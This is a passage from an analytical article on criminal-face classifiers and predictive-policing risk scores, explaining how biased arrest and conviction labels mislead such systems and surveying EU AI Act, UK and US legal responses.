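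Even if a link of that size existed for crime, it would be almost useless to police. Suppose 5% of men are offenders, and a classifier flags 55% of them and 45% of everyone else. A flagged man would have a 6% chance of being an offender, compared with 5% for a man chosen at random.

### Twins, team photographs and human judges

The twins in the comparison that Bowyer and colleagues suggest share their age, sex and ancestry, so a classifier could not tell them apart by any of those. They also share nearly all their genes, so a classifier that succeeded would have found something they acquired during their lives, rather than the inborn signs Lombroso was looking for.

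Their other design pairs two lookalikes from one team photograph, so the camera, lighting and occasion would be the same for both faces, and differences in age and race would be smaller.

Either design would be a great improvement on comparing police photographs with pictures from the web. But both take their labels from the authorities. Suppose each pair has one person from Group A in the earlier example and one from Group B, and only one of them has a conviction. The chance that it is the person from Group B is

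(0.03 × 0.98) / (0.03 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.97) ≈ 60%

A classifier could therefore be right in 60% of pairs by always choosing the Group B face, although the two groups offend equally often.

The two Cornell studies of human judges have the same weakness. Valla and colleagues, who compared mugshots with campus photographs, thought Alexander Todorov, a psychologist who studies first impressions, was too reluctant to conclude that they can be accurate. Bowyer and colleagues reply that Todorov's work shows people tend to agree about a face, which does not make them right.

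Bowyer and colleagues report that Royer's (2018) single-source study found accuracy slightly above chance. They say Royer thought information other than the face probably has a large influence on decisions, and warned against using the results in criminal justice.

A result above chance is hard to interpret even with good photographs. If participants and jurors share an idea of what a criminal looks like, the participants will be fairly good at guessing whom the jurors convicted. Wilson and Rule's follow-up found something similar for sentencing. Participants who saw only photographs of real convicts proposed sentences that matched the ones the courts had imposed.

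### The Harrisburg announcement

In May 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that it said could predict whether someone was a criminal from a picture of their face, "with 80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias". The press release said the software was intended to help police prevent crime. After a public outcry, the university took the release down at the request of the faculty involved and said the faculty were updating the paper to address concerns, as Bowyer and colleagues recount.

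The university had said that Springer Nature would publish the paper. In June, more than 1,000 researchers and other experts signed an open letter organised by the Coalition for Critical Technology. They asked Springer Nature to withdraw any offer to publish and to condemn the use of criminal-justice statistics to predict criminality. They argued that arrest and conviction records reflect racial bias in policing and the courts, so no program trained on them can be free of racial bias.

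Springer Nature replied that it had never accepted the paper. It said the researchers had submitted the paper to a conference whose proceedings it planned to publish, and that the series editor had decided on 16 June, about a week before the letter, to reject it after peer review.

The letter answers the claim of "no racial bias" well. Even if the software had made errors equally often for every racial group, its developers would have measured those errors against official records, which can be more complete for some groups than for others. But the letter treats the bias as more uniform than the evidence suggests. The gap in detection varies in size and direction by offence, as the comparison of drug arrests with arrests for robbery and assault showed.

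### Could researchers correct the labels?

Wu and Zhang originally claimed that a computer classifier, unlike a human judge, has "no biases whatsoever" from past experience, race or politics. In their reply to critics, they admitted that treating a court conviction as "ground truth", the correct answer for the program to learn, had been "a serious oversight on our part". A classifier has no prejudices before training, but it learns to reproduce the decisions that produced its labels.

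Some of those decisions are wrong. Bowyer and colleagues illustrate their paper with a photograph of Thomas Doswell, who served 19 years for a crime he did not commit before DNA evidence freed him. Restricting the data to people who pleaded guilty would not remove every wrongful conviction. Bowyer and colleagues cite a report that 15% of exonerated people had pleaded guilty, and that the share was 66% among those exonerated of drug crimes.

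Wu and Zhang still maintained that statistical methods can deal with both random and systematic errors in labels. In the example with two groups, such a correction is easy if we know how often courts convict offenders in each group. Dividing 2% by 20% and 3% by 30% gives an offending rate of 10% for both.

Without that knowledge, conviction rates are as ambiguous as arrest rates. The same conviction rates could also mean that courts convict 25% of offenders in both groups and 8% of Group A and 12% of Group B offend. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need photographs of people whose offending they had measured without relying on police or courts. None of the criminal-face studies had such data.

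Wu and Zhang suggested that trained experts could make the labels objective by reaching correct legal decisions regardless of what the accused looked like. Reviewers could read case files without photographs, which would keep their own reactions to faces out of the labels. But the files would still contain statements and decisions by witnesses and officers who had seen the suspect. Reviewers also could not label offenders whom nobody had suspected, because those people would have no case file.

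Their claim that machine learning can help to detect human prejudice is better supported. Ludwig and Mullainathan do this with methods much like those of the criminal-face studies, training a neural network on mugshots. The important difference is that their label was a judge's decision, and they interpreted the network's output as a prediction of that decision, not as a measure of the defendant's character.

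Datta and colleagues cite a related criticism by Andrews and colleagues that programs meant to detect character often succeed by picking up how people present themselves, which depends on culture, rather than anything biological. Grooming, which seems to have mattered to the judges in Mecklenburg County, is a clear example.

### Faces edited to look criminal

Stereotypes can make two sets of faces easy to tell apart even when neither set contains an offender, as with the computer-generated faces that Datta and colleagues studied. They asked image models directly for a person with or without a criminal record. They also described a thriller character who would turn out at the end to be innocent or to have a criminal record, and asked the models to make the person look like that character.

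When the direct request ruled out mugshots, the Google and OpenAI models complied with more than 97% of the requests. Classifiers could usually tell the "criminal" pictures from the "innocent" ones:

| Image model | Accuracy, direct request | Accuracy, thriller character |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 77% | 71% |
| OpenAI | 86% | 87% |

As a check, the researchers also trained classifiers to separate two batches of "criminal" pictures from each other, and two batches of "innocent" ones. Accuracy was close to 50%, so the classifiers were not finding differences between just any two batches. The figures in the table have margins of error of about 10 to 12 percentage points, but all are well above chance.

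Because nobody in these pictures is real, the accuracy measures only how consistently the image models draw a criminal differently from an innocent person.

The high rate of compliance also depended on the wording. An earlier version of the direct request did not rule out mugshots, and the OpenAI model refused it much more often. It refused 79% of requests to make someone look like a Black person with a criminal record, compared with 17% of requests for a Black person without one.

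A classifier trained on such pictures would have learned nothing about real offenders. It might still do better than chance at picking out people with convictions, if police, judges and jurors have the same idea of what a criminal looks like.

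## What the law prohibits and permits

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI systems that predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

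Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. According to Recital 42 of the Act's preamble, the ban follows from the presumption of innocence, so authorities should judge people on what they actually do, not on characteristics such as nationality, address, debts or type of car.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the Act. Each member state decides to what extent its regulators can fine public bodies such as the police.

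The ban is narrow, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* points out, and does not outlaw crime prediction in general. Some systems that escape it are "high-risk", which means that they are allowed but their makers and users have extra duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples. Together, the two documents suggest these answers:

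| System | Banned? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol map | No | No, if it profiles nobody |
| Score from past arrests, for someone accused or convicted of a particular crime | No | Yes |
| Score from past arrests, for someone not under suspicion | Probably | Possibly, if a court finds that the ban does not apply |
| Face classifier that police use to predict offending | Almost certainly | Does not arise if banned |
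| Score that an officer reviews | Same as without the review | Same as without the review |

### Patrol maps

The 2025 guidelines place patrol maps outside the ban because the maps assess places, not individuals. One permitted example is a system that scores areas by past crime rates to help police decide where to patrol. If software used an area's score to rate the people living there, it would be assessing individuals and the ban could apply.

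The 2026 draft also leaves crime maps off the high-risk list, so neither set of rules would apply to software like PredPol's. Article 15 of the Act requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs. The feedback loop in patrol software fits that description well, but oddly the duty does not cover crime maps.

### Where "solely" leaves doubt

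A score built from arrest records is a form of profiling, because it uses personal data to evaluate how someone may behave. Whether it is based *solely* on profiling depends on what else goes into the assessment. Under the 2025 guidelines, any other element must be "real, substantial and meaningful" to take a system outside the ban.

The law fairly clearly permits risk tools when the person is already accused or convicted of a particular crime. The guidelines allow a judge to use one when deciding on pre-trial detention, and the 2026 draft classifies a police score for detained young suspects as high-risk but legal. Tools like COMPAS and Durham's HART would probably be treated the same way.

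Lists like those in Chicago and Pasco County are harder to classify because they included people whom police did not suspect of any particular new crime. The guidelines describe a similar tool as likely to be illegal. It rates children as future offenders partly because a sibling or friend has a high score, and police then monitor those children.

The ban should probably apply to a list of possible future offenders even if the list is based on old arrests. A police force could argue that an old arrest is an objective, verifiable fact, and another of the Commission's examples gives this argument some support. In the 2026 draft, software that searches for suspects after a child goes missing is high-risk instead of banned, because it relies on registered sex offenders' past crimes and other verifiable facts. But police use that software to investigate a particular incident, while a list of possible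 future offenders isn't tied to one. An arrest record also verifies only that police arrested someone, not that the person committed the offence.

The draft adds to the confusion by excluding scores based solely on past criminal behaviour from the high-risk category for predicting offending. The ban does not mention past criminal behaviour, so read literally, a score based only on convictions could be neither banned nor in that category. The better reading is that such a score is still profiling, and is illegal if police have no other grounds for suspicion.

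Other programmes might escape the ban for different reasons. The first version of Chicago's list predicted who would be killed, and the Act classes systems that score people's risk of becoming victims as high-risk rather than banning them. Los Angeles analysts assigned points using a checklist, which probably would not count as AI because the Act's definition excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

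### Face classifiers

In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, illustrates the ban with police using AI to predict criminal behaviour solely from biometric data. Police in the EU therefore could not use a program like Wu and Zhang's to pick likely offenders out of a crowd. Researchers could still build one, because the Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research.

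Detecting past convictions should not exempt a classifier from the ban on crime prediction if police use the result to decide who is likely to offend. A seller might argue that it does, because the guidelines describe the banned predictions as forward-looking. The Act has no separate ban on inferring criminality from a face. Its ban on sorting people by biometric data covers only inferences about race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation.

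### Scores that an officer reviews

An officer's approval does not make a banned system legal. The exception applies only when facts link a person to a crime before police use the software. If software flags a man with no known link to any crime, and an officer reads his file and agrees with the score, the exception does not apply because the suspicion began with the software. Detectives who already have messages in which he tries to buy guns for a robbery may use software to help assess his involvement.

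Adding a human reviewer does not remove a system from the high-risk category. The European Commission expects reviewers to have the training and authority to challenge the software's output. But even a careful reviewer cannot correct label bias from one person's file, because the file does not show how many similar offences by other people went undetected.

### What the high-risk duties require of the label

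Article 10 is the closest the Act comes to a rule about labels. Developers of high-risk systems must state their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". They must also assess whether the data are suitable, look for biases and identify gaps.

A developer who trained a reoffending score on rearrests should therefore have to write down that rearrest stands in for reoffending. That record would be useful, but the developer would not have to show that the two match. Good calibration for arrest could pass as evidence of accuracy, even for scores like those in the two-district example, which carried no information about offending.

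Outsiders may never see the stated assumptions, because developers of police risk scores can assess their own compliance, and they register these systems in a non-public part of the EU database.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Police could therefore use a risk score they bought in 2026 for almost four years before the duties applied to it.

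The amendments left Article 5(1)(d) and the list of high-risk police uses unchanged, but made it easier to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, including in systems that are not high-risk. The maker of a patrol map could use such data where strictly necessary to check which groups get the extra patrols, but it has no duty to do so, and the data would not reveal unrecorded crimes.

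### Britain: equality and data-protection law

Britain has no equivalent of the EU ban, so legal challenges there have relied on more general laws. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races and sexes. In the *Bridges* case in 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this duty by using live facial recognition without checking whether the software was biased. The court held that the manufacturer's wish to keep its training data secret did not excuse the force from this duty.

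That case was about identifying people, but the duty also applies when police forecast crime. The duty would not necessarily require police to examine the label. A force could compare a score's error rates for Black and White people, using rearrest as the outcome, and still miss the bias in rearrest itself.

Data-protection law helped end the Gangs Matrix, a list on which London's Metropolitan Police scored people for their risk of gang violence. In 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, found that the force had broken the law, partly because the list did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders. The force accepted in a 2022 settlement that it had run the list unlawfully, and scrapped it in 2024.

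The Data Protection Act 2018 also requires police, as far as possible, to distinguish facts from personal assessments, and suspects from people with convictions. A score that counted every arrest as a proven offence would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. But the rules concern the records police hold about each person, so they do not address offences that nobody recorded.

### The United States: city bans and civil-rights law

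In June 2020 Santa Cruz, California, whose police had helped to develop PredPol, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. The council can still approve a system, but only if it finds that peer-reviewed research supports the technology and its data, and that the system will not perpetuate bias. This is the closest any rule in force comes to requiring someone to justify the label before police use the software. Evidence that a program predicts recorded crime accurately should not be enough, because it does not show that the records are sound.

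New Orleans banned predictive policing in December 2020, and Oakland did so in January 2021. Unlike the EU's ban, these city bans also cover patrol maps. They bind only the city's own departments, so a county sheriff or the Border Patrol could use similar software on the same streets. Later councils can also loosen such laws, as New Orleans did in 2022 when it relaxed its limits on facial recognition.

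State rules have mostly dealt with risk scores used in court. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing if they received written warnings about the scores' limits. A 2019 Idaho law opens the data and records behind pre-trial risk tools to public inspection, even if a company considers them trade secrets. Defendants there should be able to find out what outcome a tool predicts, but the law does not require that outcome to be a good measure of offending.

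Congress has not passed a law on police forecasting, and general civil-rights law is difficult to use against label bias. Under the Constitution, people who allege racial discrimination must usually prove that officials intended it. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers police forces that receive federal money, but since 2001 private individuals have not been able to sue under it over unequal effects alone. The Justice Department withdrew its rules against such effects in December 2025.

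A developer who uses arrests because no better label is available may not intend to discriminate, so even strong evidence of unequal detection rates might not be enough to win a case. The Pasco County residents had an easier task because they could challenge what deputies did at their homes without showing that the scores were biased.

### A ban on judging character by appearance

Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson propose a much broader ban in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They want US lawmakers to abolish software that infers things such as character, abilities or future prospects from people's physical or behavioural characteristics. They suggest declaring such software unfair and deceptive under consumer law, however accurate it is, and also using biometric privacy and civil-rights laws against it.

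A ban on criminal-face classifiers would avoid the need to find a good label for criminality. Such a classifier would be illegal even if it predicted convictions better than chance in a careful test. That is sensible, because convictions may partly reflect how jurors react to a face.

The proposal's weakness is its breadth, since it also covers inferences about body composition, which may have medical uses. A carelessly written law could also obstruct research like Ludwig and Mullainathan's, which used mugshots to study how judges react to faces.

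### Regulation by audit

Another option is to allow these systems and require audits. *Facing Identity* (Santo, 2024) describes the best-known audit of face software, *Gender Shades* by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. *Gender Shades* found that commercial systems were over 30% less accurate for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned men. The audit led to calls for more representative training data.

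Santo objects that this approach leaves open the more basic question of whether software can infer innate characteristics from a face at all. The objection is especially strong for criminality, because an auditor who checked a face classifier against convictions would repeat the developer's mistake.

Audits make more sense for patrol maps and court scores, because police and judges would still have to make these decisions if the software were banned, often using the same records. An audit can compare the software with decisions made without it. It could also examine the label if the law specified what to check. For a patrol map, the auditor would need to know where officers went, which incidents they discovered themselves and how reporting rates differ between districts. For a court score, the auditor could use sensitivity analysis to find which decisions depend on the assumed detection rates.

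None of the EU, UK or US rules specifically requires these checks.
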